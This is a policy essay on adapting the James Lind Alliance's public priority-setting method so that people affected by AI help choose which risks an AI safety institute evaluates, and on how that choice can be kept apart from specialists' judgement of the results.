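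Whoever chooses the subject controls part of the evaluation agenda. If AISI's staff always chose it, the public might rank ten questions about advice but never get to ask for tests of discrimination. The residents drawn by lot could instead choose each new partnership's subject from a public list of suggestions.

#### The survey question

The digital mental health partnership asked people what questions they had about using digital technology for mental health problems, which suits people who already think in terms of questions. *What are important areas where better technology would support women's health?* describes a project that adapted the JLA steps to ask about unmet needs instead, because needs cover more than gaps in research.

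An AI partnership could ask, "Has advice from an AI system ever caused a problem for you or someone you know? What worries you about this kind of advice in the future?" People could then describe both problems they know of and dangers that haven't happened yet. Practitioners would answer a similar question about the people they help. Because both versions are about dangers, they should produce fewer general calls for regulation than the American vote, which asked people what they wanted to "make sure" of.

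Organisers would also need to check who was answering their survey while there was still time to reach others. Halfway through its first survey, the digital mental health partnership found that it needed more responses from men, young and older people, people from ethnic minorities, and people in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. It then approached organisations that could reach them.

#### Sorting the answers

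An information specialist would merge similar answers, as in a JLA partnership, and separate worries that a test could investigate from those it could not. For example, "I want the right to speak to a human" is a demand for a rule, which AISI could not satisfy with an experiment. The partnership should pass it to a regulator or government department that could act on it. *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* describes a precedent in which Diabetes UK passed suggestions about improving services, which were outside its partnership's remit, to its own quality department.

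AI could do some of the sorting. Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan (2025), in *The potential role of AI in research priority setting exercises*, point out that AI tools are fast and cheap but their decisions are opaque. Opacity matters more when people are complaining about AI, since they might reasonably object to a chatbot deciding what they meant. In the digital mental health partnership, two researchers independently categorised 90 questions and compared the results. An AI partnership could have two people do the same with a random sample before relying on a model to sort the rest.

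#### Checking existing evaluations

JLA partnerships rely mainly on systematic reviews to decide whether research has answered a question. Because reviews of AI tests may be missing or out of date, the specialist would also have to search individual evaluations. A question could count as answered only if good published tests

- used AI systems that people still use, or very similar ones
- covered the people and situations that the question is about
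- measured what people did with the AI's answers, if the question concerns their behaviour.

Many existing tests would not meet the last condition. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), evaluations that involve people typically have them rate an AI system's answers rather than use the system themselves. When Google assessed whether its Gemini models could help someone make weapons, for example, it asked experts to judge the answers to 50 questions. Ratings can identify wrong advice, but they do not measure whether anyone would follow it.

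A partnership could more easily check whether existing tests had answered a question if testers stated what they had left out. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* recommends that every published benchmark, or standard test, list the languages, legal systems and uses it covers and those it doesn't. The partnership could then see that a test of legal advice in American English had not answered a question about tenants in Wales.

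#### Ranking and publishing

The second survey could be long, so each voter might see only part of the list. In the digital mental health partnership, each person chose from a random 45 of the 134 questions, so about 210 people saw each question. Random selection is fair because no question gets more attention due to its place on the list.

The AI partnership would count the votes of affected people, residents and practitioners separately and send each group's top eight questions to the workshop, giving at most 24. A question that only one group cares about could then reach the workshop. *Identifying research priorities for pituitary adenoma surgery* describes a similar approach, used when patients and professionals disagreed, in which the shortlist of 21 questions included the top ten from each side. The workshop could follow the JLA's rules unchanged.

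Publishing a top ten would probably not be enough. The James Lind Alliance warns that NIHR is unlikely to act on a list alone, and suggests explaining why each question matters and what evidence already exists. An AI partnership could publish a page on each question that gives this information, shows how each group voted and names the organisations best placed to investigate it. It could also publish the affected people's own ranking next to the agreed one, much as Potter and colleagues recommended for breast cancer surgery.

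### From a worry about overreliance to a test

Suppose a woman answers the first survey by writing, "My mum used to ring me or the bank. Now she does whatever the chatbot says and never checks." Several hundred other people make similar comments about relatives, colleagues or themselves.

Her comment could lead to more than one study. She might fear that her mother will lose money, that her mother will forget how to manage her own affairs, or that the phone calls will stop. Only the first fear is about mistakes, and researchers would need to follow people for months to study the others. The information specialist should therefore write separate summary questions, and the users and workers on the steering group should check that each one still expresses a worry people had. The question about mistakes might be, "Do people follow wrong advice from AI about money without checking it?"

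Like a James Lind Alliance (JLA) summary question, a question about an AI risk needs a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. For example, the population could be adults who are not financial professionals, and the intervention would be a chatbot's advice about everyday money decisions. The comparison would be making the same decisions without a chatbot, and the outcome would be the number of mistakes. The testable question would then be, "When a chatbot gives adults wrong advice about everyday money decisions, do they make more mistakes than they would without it?"

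In a simple test, researchers could recruit 600 adults and give each of them 20 decisions that have a clear right answer, such as whether a message from a bank is genuine. A computer would randomly assign half the volunteers to decide without a chatbot. The others would see a chatbot's advice, which would be correct for 15 decisions and deliberately wrong for five. Those five would vary from person to person, so that the wrong advice didn't always fall on the hardest decisions. Everyone could also open a reliable reference page before answering. Afterwards, the researchers would tell the volunteers which advice was wrong.

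| Invented results | Without a chatbot | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes when the chatbot's advice was wrong | 30% | 55% |
| Mistakes when the chatbot's advice was correct | 30% | 10% |
| Average mistakes in 20 decisions | 6 | 4.25 |
| Decisions for which people opened the reference page | 40% | 15% |

Wrong advice raised the rate of mistakes by 25 percentage points. This difference, in the first row, is the main measure. People with a chatbot also checked less often, as the daughter described.

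Yet the volunteers with a chatbot made fewer mistakes overall, because its advice was usually correct. If they kept responding to right and wrong advice in the same way, the chatbot would do more harm than good only if it was wrong more than 44% of the time. (At 44%, their error rate would be 0.44 × 55% + 0.56 × 10%, or about 30%, the same as without a chatbot.) In practice, people might trust a chatbot less if they noticed that it was often wrong. The test also counts all mistakes equally, although falling for a fake message from a bank could cost far more than choosing a poor savings account.

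### Giving the list force

JLA lists do not oblige anyone to act. An AI safety institute could promise, for example, to reply publicly to each priority, reserve part of its budget for the list or pay outside researchers to study the questions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a framework for judging how far an organisation uses democratic processes to make its decisions. By that standard, replying publicly would change little because the institute would still make every decision, whereas reserving money would let the partnership make some of them.

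#### A public reply to each priority

AISI could have three months to say whether it would test each question, pass it to another organisation or decline it, and why. A year later, it would report what had happened. This would take few resources and would work even for questions that AISI has good reason to decline.

A duty to reply might have helped in children's cancer research, where Bish and colleagues found that five questions had no funding even though funders were largely content with what they supported. If each organisation had replied to every question, the gaps would have been obvious much sooner.

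Replies can also be vague, as OpenAI's was to the American voters in 2023. In each reply, AISI would need to name the test, the team responsible and the deadline, or clearly refuse.

#### A reserved share of the budget

Health research offers little direct evidence about reserving money for a public list, because NIHR does not appear to set aside a fixed share of its funding for JLA questions. It does reserve money for other purposes. For example, Health and Care Research Wales listed an October 2025 NIHR competition for under-represented professions.

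Suppose an institute had £20 million for testing and reserved 5%, or £1 million. The James Lind Alliance puts the typical cost of a national Health Technology Assessment trial at more than £1 million, so the reserved money would not pay for one. Experiments like the overreliance test would cost much less. Paying 600 volunteers £10 each would cost £6,000, and staff time and other expenses would add to that.

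The main danger is that an institute could meet its 5% with tests it had already planned, if the questions were as broad as some of those in children's cancer. To prevent this, it would have to publish its plans before the partnership reported and spend the reserved money only on tests outside those plans.

#### Themed grants for outside researchers

Health research has the most experience with themed grants, including NIHR's standing calls on JLA questions. The earlier NHS programmes suggest that commissioning can broaden what scientists study. Outside researchers could also take on questions that an institute lacks the right staff to study. For example, a university team that studies how people manage money might design a better overreliance test than a team of computer scientists.

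Some health funders found that a call for research can attract few good proposals or be too badly worded for anyone to use. Organisers should therefore keep some of the partnership's members involved, and set aside money to pay them, until the grants have been awarded. One partnership leader told the Staley team that they had "underestimated the work" needed after the top ten priorities were chosen.

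Grants would also suit questions about public chatbots, which university researchers can test, better than questions about unreleased models. AISI depends on companies' cooperation to test unreleased models, and companies might not give grant holders the same access.

An institute trying this for the first time could reply to all ten priorities and reserve a small sum for grants on two or three of them. It should announce the sum before the first survey opens, because if it waited until it had seen the list, it could offer less money for questions it didn't like.

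## Can the public choose the questions without judging the results?

If an AI safety institute adopted a version of the JLA process, the public would help choose what to test, while specialists would run the tests and judge the results. The argument for dividing the work this way has four steps:

1. Which harms matter most is a question of values.
2. Knowing how AI works gives nobody special authority over values, so the people affected should help decide.
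3. What a test shows is a question of fact, and specialists are better at answering it.
4. The two decisions are separate, so one group can choose the questions and another can judge the results.

This is a good argument for giving the public a say in which AI risks to test, but it makes that choice look easier to separate from judging the results than it is.

### Facts in the choice of questions

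Ranking risks takes facts as well as values. Suppose a man ranks phone scams that imitate a relative's voice above bad medical advice from chatbots. He may think the scams are worse, or only that they are more common. If he is wrong about how common they are, correcting him could change his ranking without changing his values.

The James Lind Alliance (JLA) gives participants one kind of fact by checking which questions research has already answered. An AI partnership could also give participants estimates of how common and how severe each harm is. Whoever wrote the estimates could steer the vote, so participants should hear from specialists who disagree.

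In the 1920s, the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that citizens could not know enough to have a useful opinion on every public question, and that experts should do more of the governing. The philosopher John Dewey replied that experts who never heard what people needed would end up serving the few. He would leave investigations to experts, but he wanted the public to tell them its needs and then judge what their findings meant for its own concerns.

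A partnership partly answers Lippmann's objection, because it asks a small group to spend time on a few dozen questions about one subject. Dewey's view is harder to reconcile with a strict division of labour, because he also wanted the public to have a role after the results came in.

### Values in the judgement of results

Judging a result also involves deciding which mistakes to risk. In a hypothetical test, researchers randomly assign volunteers to respond to a set of messages, some of them scams, with or without a chatbot's help. Without the chatbot, 10% of people fall for a scam. A harmless chatbot would leave that figure unchanged, while a harmful one would raise it to 15%. Chance alone can produce a gap between the groups, so the researchers need a rule for how large the gap must be before they call the chatbot harmful.

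| People in each group | Gap that raises the alarm | Harmless chatbots wrongly flagged | Harmful chatbots missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4 percentage points or more | 6% | 33% |
| 300 | 2 percentage points or more | 23% | 12% |
| 1,200 | 2.5 percentage points or more | 2% | 3% |

With 300 people in each group, the stricter rule limits false alarms against companies but misses a third of the harmful chatbots. The looser rule catches more of them but wrongly flags almost a quarter of the harmless ones. Statisticians can calculate these percentages, but they have no special authority to decide whether delaying a product is worse than a pensioner losing their savings. With funding to recruit more people, they can make the trade-off less severe.

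The size of a harm raises the same problem. The overreliance test could measure how many extra mistakes people make when a chatbot is wrong, but not how many are too many. Doctors make similar judgements about how much a patient must improve for a treatment to be worthwhile. Kirwan, Heilberg and colleagues (2003) show how 38 rheumatologists judged the changes in five patients' arthritis, and report that such judgements could be diametrically opposed. The paper lists defining important changes as one way patients can contribute to research.

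### Deciding what to measure

Someone also has to decide what a test will measure. In medicine, the results a trial measures are called outcomes. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017) defines a core outcome set as the minimum that all trials of a condition should measure and report. These sets exist partly because researchers otherwise measure different things. A survey of 10,000 schizophrenia trials, for example, found 2,194 different scales. Developers of a core outcome set usually agree first on what to measure and then on how to measure it.

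#### How patients added fatigue

OMERACT, an international network that works on outcomes in rheumatology, held its first conference in 1992. Doctors and methodologists agreed on a core set of outcomes for rheumatoid arthritis that covered pain, tender joints, swollen joints, physical function, X-rays, and the overall opinions of the patient and the clinician. Regulators and drug companies adopted the set.

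Patients first joined the conference in 2002, when 11 attended from seven countries. They identified fatigue, disturbed sleep and a sense of well-being as important consequences of the disease that the core set left out. The organisers had found them through personal contacts, but even an unrepresentative group can point out an omission, as long as others then check whether it matters more widely.

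Specialists next had to establish whether trials could measure fatigue well. *OMERACT* (Tugwell, Boers and colleagues, 2007) describes the network's three criteria, which are that a measure must capture what it is meant to, detect differences that matter, and be practical to use. *Patient Perspective* (Kirwan, Minnock and colleagues, 2007) reports that a review found 23 fatigue scales in 71 studies, and that six of the scales had adequate evidence of meeting the criteria. Some researchers had therefore been measuring fatigue for years, but nobody had made it part of the standard set.

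The specialists also checked whether fatigue scores added information that the other measures didn't provide. If they could predict a patient's fatigue perfectly from pain, swollen joints and the other measures, there would be little point in asking about it. Using data from three sources, they tried to predict each measure from all the others and calculated how much variation remained unexplained. Fatigue accounted for 13% to 27% of the total unexplained variation, about as much as the established measures did.

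This is reasonable evidence that fatigue adds information, but random error is also impossible to predict, so an unreliable scale can look informative. When 12 patients rated their fatigue twice before starting treatment, the correlation between their two scores was only 0.65. A different scale had a higher correlation, 0.85, in a study of 15 patients. Deciding how much weight to give these figures takes statistical training.

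At a later OMERACT conference, 89% of voters agreed that studies of rheumatoid arthritis should measure fatigue whenever possible, in addition to the core set. *What have we learned from a decade of patient involvement in OMERACT* (Kirwan and de Wit, 2011) calls the work on fatigue the most important example of how patients enriched the network's research agenda.

Broadly, patients said what mattered and specialists worked out how to measure it. But at the fatigue workshop, where 20 of the 80 people were patients, they also discussed the technical evidence about the scales with everyone else. According to *Practical guidance for engaging patients in health research*, OMERACT's patient partners have full voting rights at its conferences. This means they help decide whether the evidence for a measure is good enough.

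#### Longer lists and narrower questions

Patients also seem to broaden what researchers measure in other core outcome sets. *Do patients and the public understand and feel engaged and valued* cites a review that found that sets developed with patients were more likely to include effects on people's lives. *Comparison of published core outcome sets with outcomes recommended in regulatory guidance* reports a median of eight outcomes in sets developed with patients, compared with six in sets developed without them.

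Researchers do not always use the sets. *Assessing 5-year follow-up of core outcome set uptake* examined trials registered after patients had helped develop core sets for two diseases. For hidradenitis suppurativa, a skin disease, 12 of 19 trials planned to measure the full set. For the lung disease bronchiectasis, none of 24 trials planned to measure all 18 outcomes, and only one planned to measure the five most important. The length of the list may be part of the reason. If an AI partnership asked for 18 measurements in every test, testers could easily leave some out too.

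Values also affect the exact question an analysis answers, which statisticians call the estimand. Suppose researchers give lonely people an AI companion for three months, and 40% stop using it after a week. The researchers could estimate the effect of offering the companion to everyone, including those who stopped, or they could try to estimate its effect on people who keep using it. A council deciding whether to pay for companions might want the first estimate, while a daughter worried about her father, who keeps using his, would want the second.

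The second estimate is harder to get right because people who keep using a companion may differ from those who stop. Specialists would have to find a fair comparison, but they could ask the public which estimate would be more useful. In *Starting a conversation about estimands with public partners involved in clinical trials*, a group of public partners unanimously supported being involved in such discussions. They also helped develop a tool that explains the term "estimand", since few people could join in without an explanation.

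### How specialists can change the question

Specialists can also influence the agenda after the public has chosen it, when they turn the priorities into studies. *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* warns that researchers may translate priorities back into their own conventional terms if patients and carers aren't involved at this stage. In one case, funders took a question about parenting styles to be about parents' mental illness.

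Rewording can change a question even when everyone means well. The following example is invented.

| Stage | Wording | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answer | "My son tells the chatbot everything and has stopped seeing his friends." | |
| Summary question | Do AI companions affect teenagers' friendships? | The question no longer mentions that he confides in the chatbot |
| Research question | Do teenagers feel lonelier after using an AI companion for a month? | Loneliness has replaced friendship |
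| Test | How often does the chatbot encourage simulated teenagers to see their friends? | No teenagers take part |

Each change has a sensible reason. Researchers have questionnaires for loneliness, and simulated users are cheaper than real ones and raise fewer ethical problems. But a boy who has replaced his friends with a chatbot might not feel lonely, and a chatbot might recommend seeing friends to someone who never takes the advice. The institute could therefore report a reassuring result without investigating the parent's worry.

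Some rewording is unavoidable. The simplest safeguard is to publish the original answers beside the final test, with a sentence on what the test leaves out. JLA partnerships already link survey answers to summary questions. An AI safety institute would also need to link those questions to the final test, since the largest changes may happen at that step.

Publishing the record helps only if somebody reads it in time. Two or three members of the partnership could therefore review the design before testing starts and say whether it still addresses the original worry. They would not need to approve the statistics, but if they thought the test no longer addressed the worry, the institute would have to change it or stop presenting it as a response to that priority.

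Williamson and colleagues recommend that researchers describe outcomes in patients' own words, then check the wording by asking people to think aloud as they read the draft. If several parents take "social wellbeing" to mean good manners, the researchers need a different phrase. *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* suggests giving reviewers of funding applications criteria for judging whether a proposal addresses a priority. It also points out that clinical trials do not suit every question. A few long interviews with teenagers, for example, might reveal more about their friendships than a large experiment.

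### The case for involving the public throughout

Some researchers want the public to be involved in the testing itself. In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, Nathan Matias and Megan Price recommend that people with relevant experience help design evaluations, collect data and interpret the results. They name five parts of a quantitative evaluation that public participation can improve: equipoise, explanation, measurement, inference and interpretation.

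The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which Price directs, explains the five parts in *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025). In medicine, equipoise usually means genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. HRDAG uses the term for when people who disagree or are unsure commit to a shared process and accept its outcome. For example, a company and its critics might agree on a test before either knows the result, which would be a good reason to involve both in designing it.

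Explanation means working out why an AI system produces its results. Inference concerns the conclusions that people or systems draw from patterns in data, which may be biased. For example, HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union evaluated a Pennsylvania child welfare tool and found that it unfairly labelled certain families "high risk". HRDAG says the project taught it the value of involving the public in correcting bias. Interpretation concerns what the findings mean, and HRDAG argues that affected communities have insights to contribute.

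HRDAG gives the example of using healthcare costs as a measure of health. Costs can fall because people are healthier or because they have stopped going to the doctor. Patients and healthcare providers might notice this sooner than a data scientist would.

The most direct challenge to leaving results to specialists comes from Chicago, where a court made the police release the text of complaints against officers. HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* describes how the Invisible Institute, a journalism organisation, had hundreds of volunteers read and categorise the complaints. Researchers used these categories to train a model, which then sorted the rest. They found that the police had often understated the seriousness of complaints in published summaries. For instance, the police described an incident as an inappropriate search when volunteers had classed it as sexual assault. The volunteers also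 noticed many complaints about how the police responded to reports of missing people, which led to an investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize.

Lay volunteers in Chicago did much of the work that an AI safety institute would call scoring. They probably did it well, because recognising a description of sexual assault takes care and ordinary knowledge of language rather than technical training. Data specialists built the model that applied the volunteers' judgements to the other complaints.

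Price offers these cases as evidence that participation makes AI research more reliable. They show that participation can reveal errors, but people who favour it chose the examples, and none compares the same evaluation with and without the public. Such a comparison would be fairly easy to run for scoring. Volunteers and specialists could independently categorise the same 500 complaints, and a third group could examine the disagreements without knowing who gave which answer.

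Public red-teaming also involves people in the tests. Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system misbehave. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, members of the public red-teamed chatbots from leading developers. People with varied backgrounds may think of prompts that a company's staff would not, and recognise insults that the staff would miss. They also learn how the systems fail, which could help them take part in debates about where to use AI. But organisers often choose in advance which kinds of failure to look for.

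In medical AI, involvement has mostly excluded the main technical decisions. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that participants helped select variables, label data and improve explanations, while developers largely determined the models. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools*, a review of tools for cancer care, found limited evidence that involvement affected decisions about safety.

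A trial of how to tell surgical patients about AI gave the public almost the opposite role to the one it has in a JLA partnership. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* reports that three advisers with lived experience helped improve the trial's materials, and a public group influenced how the findings were interpreted. But public contributors had no authority over which outcomes the trial measured, so they could help explain what a fall in anxiety meant to patients but couldn't choose to measure something else instead.

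### Why specialists should still judge the evidence

For some AI risks, lay people could not score the answers. If a chatbot gives instructions for making a toxin, only someone who knows chemistry can tell whether they would work, and showing them to a public panel could be dangerous. Mistakes in the testing itself are safe to show a panel but hard to spot. A chatbot might score well because the questions were in its training data, or a tester might underestimate a model by giving it too little time.

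Results also need to be judged consistently. An institute may want to compare this year's model with last year's, which it can't do if each new panel applies a different standard. Specialists can also be inconsistent, as the rheumatologists were, but they can write down scoring rules, have two people apply them separately and measure how often the two agree.

People who choose a question may also want a particular answer. Someone whose father lost his savings after following a chatbot's advice has a good reason to ask for a test, but might find it hard to accept that the chatbot usually helps. Specialists may be biased too, because they may want to defend a test they designed or stay on good terms with the companies that give them access. Expertise alone doesn't make a judge impartial, so the institute should also settle the main outcome and the scoring rules before it sees any results, and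 let outside specialists check the analysis.

Lay people can still supply some of the scores. If the question is whether teenagers find a chatbot's reply threatening, their reactions are the data. Specialists would decide how many teenagers to ask and how to combine their ratings, much as they do when patients rate their own pain.

### A division that could work

If the public ranked the questions and then left, specialists would make too many decisions about values. It would be better to divide the work by type of decision rather than by stage. The table shows how an AI partnership might do this.

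| Decision | Who makes it | What others contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms to test for | The partnership | Specialists explain what evidence exists and what they could test |
| What to measure | The partnership | Specialists rule out anything they cannot measure well |
| How to measure it | Specialists | Partnership members say whether the test still fits the original worry |
| How much harm would be too much | The partnership, before the test | Specialists explain how small an effect the test could detect |
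| What the test found | Specialists | Outside specialists check the analysis |
| What to do about it | Ministers, regulators or companies | The partnership comments on what the findings mean for the people affected |

The partnership would then have more influence over a study than a JLA partnership usually has, but it could not overrule the evidence. In the scam test, for example, the partnership might agree beforehand that a chatbot is unacceptable if it causes at least five more people in every hundred to fall for a scam. Suppose the test finds six more, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 11. The specialists would have to report that the chatbot probably does some harm, but the test cannot show whether the harm reaches the limit. The partnership could ask for a larger test or argue that the chatbot should be withdrawn in the meantime, but it could not record the result as a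 clear failure.

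## Where does the comparison with health research break down?

A partnership on chatbots' financial advice would be fairly similar to a health partnership. People already use chatbots, some have lost money by following their advice, and researchers can test the products as soon as companies release them. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI are harder subjects for the James Lind Alliance (JLA) process. Nobody has lived through the worst possible disasters, which may also be unlikely. Governments keep information about some threats secret, the technology changes quickly, and companies decide who may test their newest models.

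### No experience of the worst risks

Patients with arthritis lived with fatigue, so they could tell researchers that it mattered, but nobody has experienced a pandemic started with AI's help. Lay people would have to rank that risk from news reports, films and guesswork, so specialists are unlikely to learn anything new from their ranking.

Specialists have not lived through such a disaster either. They know how AI systems work, but that doesn't always help them foresee the systems' effects on the world. As Brauner, Glawe and colleagues note in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), experts' forecasts tend to be only slightly more accurate than other people's. Specialists also disagree about which risks matter most. Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 specialists to choose the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most. Only 26.8% chose the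 most popular risk, weapons and cyberattacks. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

Lay people may also know what a disaster does, even if they don't know how AI could cause one. A nurse who worked through a failure of her hospital's computers could say which patients were soon in danger and which records nobody could find. AISI could use that knowledge, because it begins its work on cyberattacks by identifying scenarios that would do serious harm. But the nurse could not help AISI judge whether a model could carry out such an attack.

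The public's lack of experience seriously limits what it can add about how AI might cause a catastrophe. It is less of a limit when the question is what the consequences would be, and hardly one for harms that people already encounter. The fairness argument for involving the public holds in all three cases, because people have a stake in preventing a disaster even if they have never lived through one. The specialists in Saeri and colleagues' study judged AI users and other affected people to be highly vulnerable to nearly all 24 risks.

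### Unlikely disasters

People may rank a risk highly because they can easily picture it, and neglect an unlikely catastrophe that would kill millions. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, but the risk that moves someone to campaign isn't necessarily the one they would rank first after a day's discussion.

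Brauner and colleagues compared lay and expert views more directly by asking 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of these, chosen at random, so about 230 members of the public and 25 experts rated each one. The table shows average ratings on a scale from −100 (will not happen, or very bad) to +100 (will happen, or very good).

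| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Good or bad, experts | Good or bad, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | −80.8 | −43.4 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | +18.1 | −50.8 | −45.8 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −21.6 | +25.9 | −47.9 | −43.5 |
| divides society | +43.8 | +42.4 | −78.1 | −40.1 |

The public thought disaster much more likely than the experts did, so the results don't suggest that lay people dismiss catastrophes as impossible. The last column is more worrying because the public, on average, rated the destruction of humanity no worse than an increase in loneliness, whereas the experts rated it far worse.

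The survey is weak evidence that Germans are indifferent to extinction, because the typical participant finished the whole survey in less than ten minutes and some may have treated the idea as science fiction. But an institute that ranked risks by quick ratings like these would give almost no weight to the number of people a disaster could kill.

Across all 71 statements, the two groups agreed more about how good or bad each outcome would be (their average ratings had a correlation of 0.86) than about how likely it was (0.73). This supports having specialists supply the facts while the public helps judge their importance. The experts were a convenience sample, mostly from Germany, and they answered before the latest AI systems existed, so their views on losing control may have changed.

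#### Experts and everyday harms

Experts also worry about more ordinary harms. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, the team's account published by Responsible AI UK, suggests that existential threat was not their main concern. Among the specialists surveyed by Saeri and colleagues, overreliance and unsafe use came eighth when they chose their top concerns but 20th when they rated severity.

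The line between everyday harms and catastrophes is not always clear either. Saeri and colleagues' specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. They put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information, which many people already encounter. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so the percentages are not a good measure of the risk of mass death. They do suggest that a test the public wanted because of everyday harms could sometimes help prevent a catastrophe.

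#### Whether discussion changes people's minds

A partnership could explain unlikely disasters to participants before they voted. In March 2026, the physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measured how an event at Harvard affected people's views. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

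Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report answers from 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, but 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

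The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and one of the researchers was the main speaker. The results show that an hour of discussion can change newcomers' views, but not that it makes those views more accurate. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a stronger design. In October 2025, the lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss rules for AI in work, healthcare and housing, and compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people. An institute could use this design to test whether balanced briefings change how people rank catastrophic risks.

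Talking about catastrophes doesn't necessarily make people forget present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich. The University of Zurich reports that people remained concerned about present problems even after seeing apocalyptic warnings.

Briefings would help, but their effect is too uncertain to let one public ranking decide how much an institute spends on catastrophic risks. A separate programme for those risks would be safer. Specialists and ministers would choose those risks, mainly for their severity, and the partnership could then set priorities for the rest of the agenda. Ministers would have to divide the money between the two, and they could ask the public about that as well.

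### Secret threats and tests

A JLA partnership publishes a record that links people's survey answers to its final list. An AI safety institute can't always be so open. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that working out how AI could cause harm often requires "highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm and about threat actors". If the institute told workshop participants which questions about toxins a model had answered, one of them could pass that information to an attacker.

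People need much less detail to choose which risk to test than to test it. They can decide how much the danger of biological weapons matters without learning how to make one. AISI already names misuse of AI in science as one of the risks it works on, while withholding its work on the subject.

Secrecy causes more trouble when a partnership checks which questions researchers have already answered. A specialist with security clearance could read the secret results and tell the partnership only whether each question was answered, partly answered or unanswered. Participants would have to trust the specialist's judgments, and outsiders could not check them as they can in a JLA partnership.

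METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, faced a similar problem when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

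AISI could do the same for a public list by publishing which priorities it had tested in secret and who had checked the work. It should also explain why each test was kept secret. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to avoid helping other AI developers, which is as much a commercial worry as a safety one. A company's wish to protect its products would be a weaker reason than the risk of helping a terrorist for keeping the public from learning about a danger.

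Lay people can sometimes handle secrets. In terrorism trials, English juries have heard evidence that judges kept from the press and public. A small lay panel with security clearance could see some of AISI's results. But clearance would probably exclude some people whose views the institute needs, and members who served for years might come to think like officials. Replacing members every year or two would reduce the second problem.

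An ordinary partnership cannot work on the details of weapons and some cyberattacks, because those details have to stay secret. Secrecy is a much smaller obstacle for risks such as bad advice, discrimination or emotional dependence, where the institute could publish nearly everything.

### A slow process and fast-changing models

The James Lind Alliance expects a partnership to last 12 to 18 months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software.

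Over 15 months, the middle of the JLA's range, task length would double about 4.2 times (15 ÷ 3.6), a roughly 18-fold increase. The best public models can already complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours about half the time. If the trend continued, models released when the partnership finished could do the same with tasks that take a person about 12 working weeks.

| Time taken to agree a list | Doublings | Increase in task length |
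|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| 15 months | 4.2 | 18-fold |
| 18 months | 5.0 | 32-fold |

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A change of 10% either way would put the increase over 15 months between about 14-fold and 25-fold. The task lengths are less certain, because one plausible kind of error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. But an error that affected old and new models equally would leave the growth rate unchanged.

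An 18-fold increase in task length does not make a model 18 times as dangerous, and models have improved less at work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful. So far, faster models have not removed the need for people to decide what is worth testing.

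#### Questions that last longer than models

A good question can stay relevant through many generations of models. People will still need to know whether users follow wrong financial advice without checking it, even if the answer changes with each new chatbot. In palliative care, the question ranked first in 2015 was still in the top ten a decade later. A question like "Can AI copy my voice from a short recording?" would go out of date much sooner. Partnerships should therefore ask what might happen to people and leave specialists to work out which AI abilities to test.

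Once researchers have built a test, they can often repeat it quickly. The AI Security Institute estimates that its automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. Its most thorough assessments, which can include experiments with volunteers, may take several weeks. A list of priorities that took 15 months to agree on could still guide tests of every model released in the following years.

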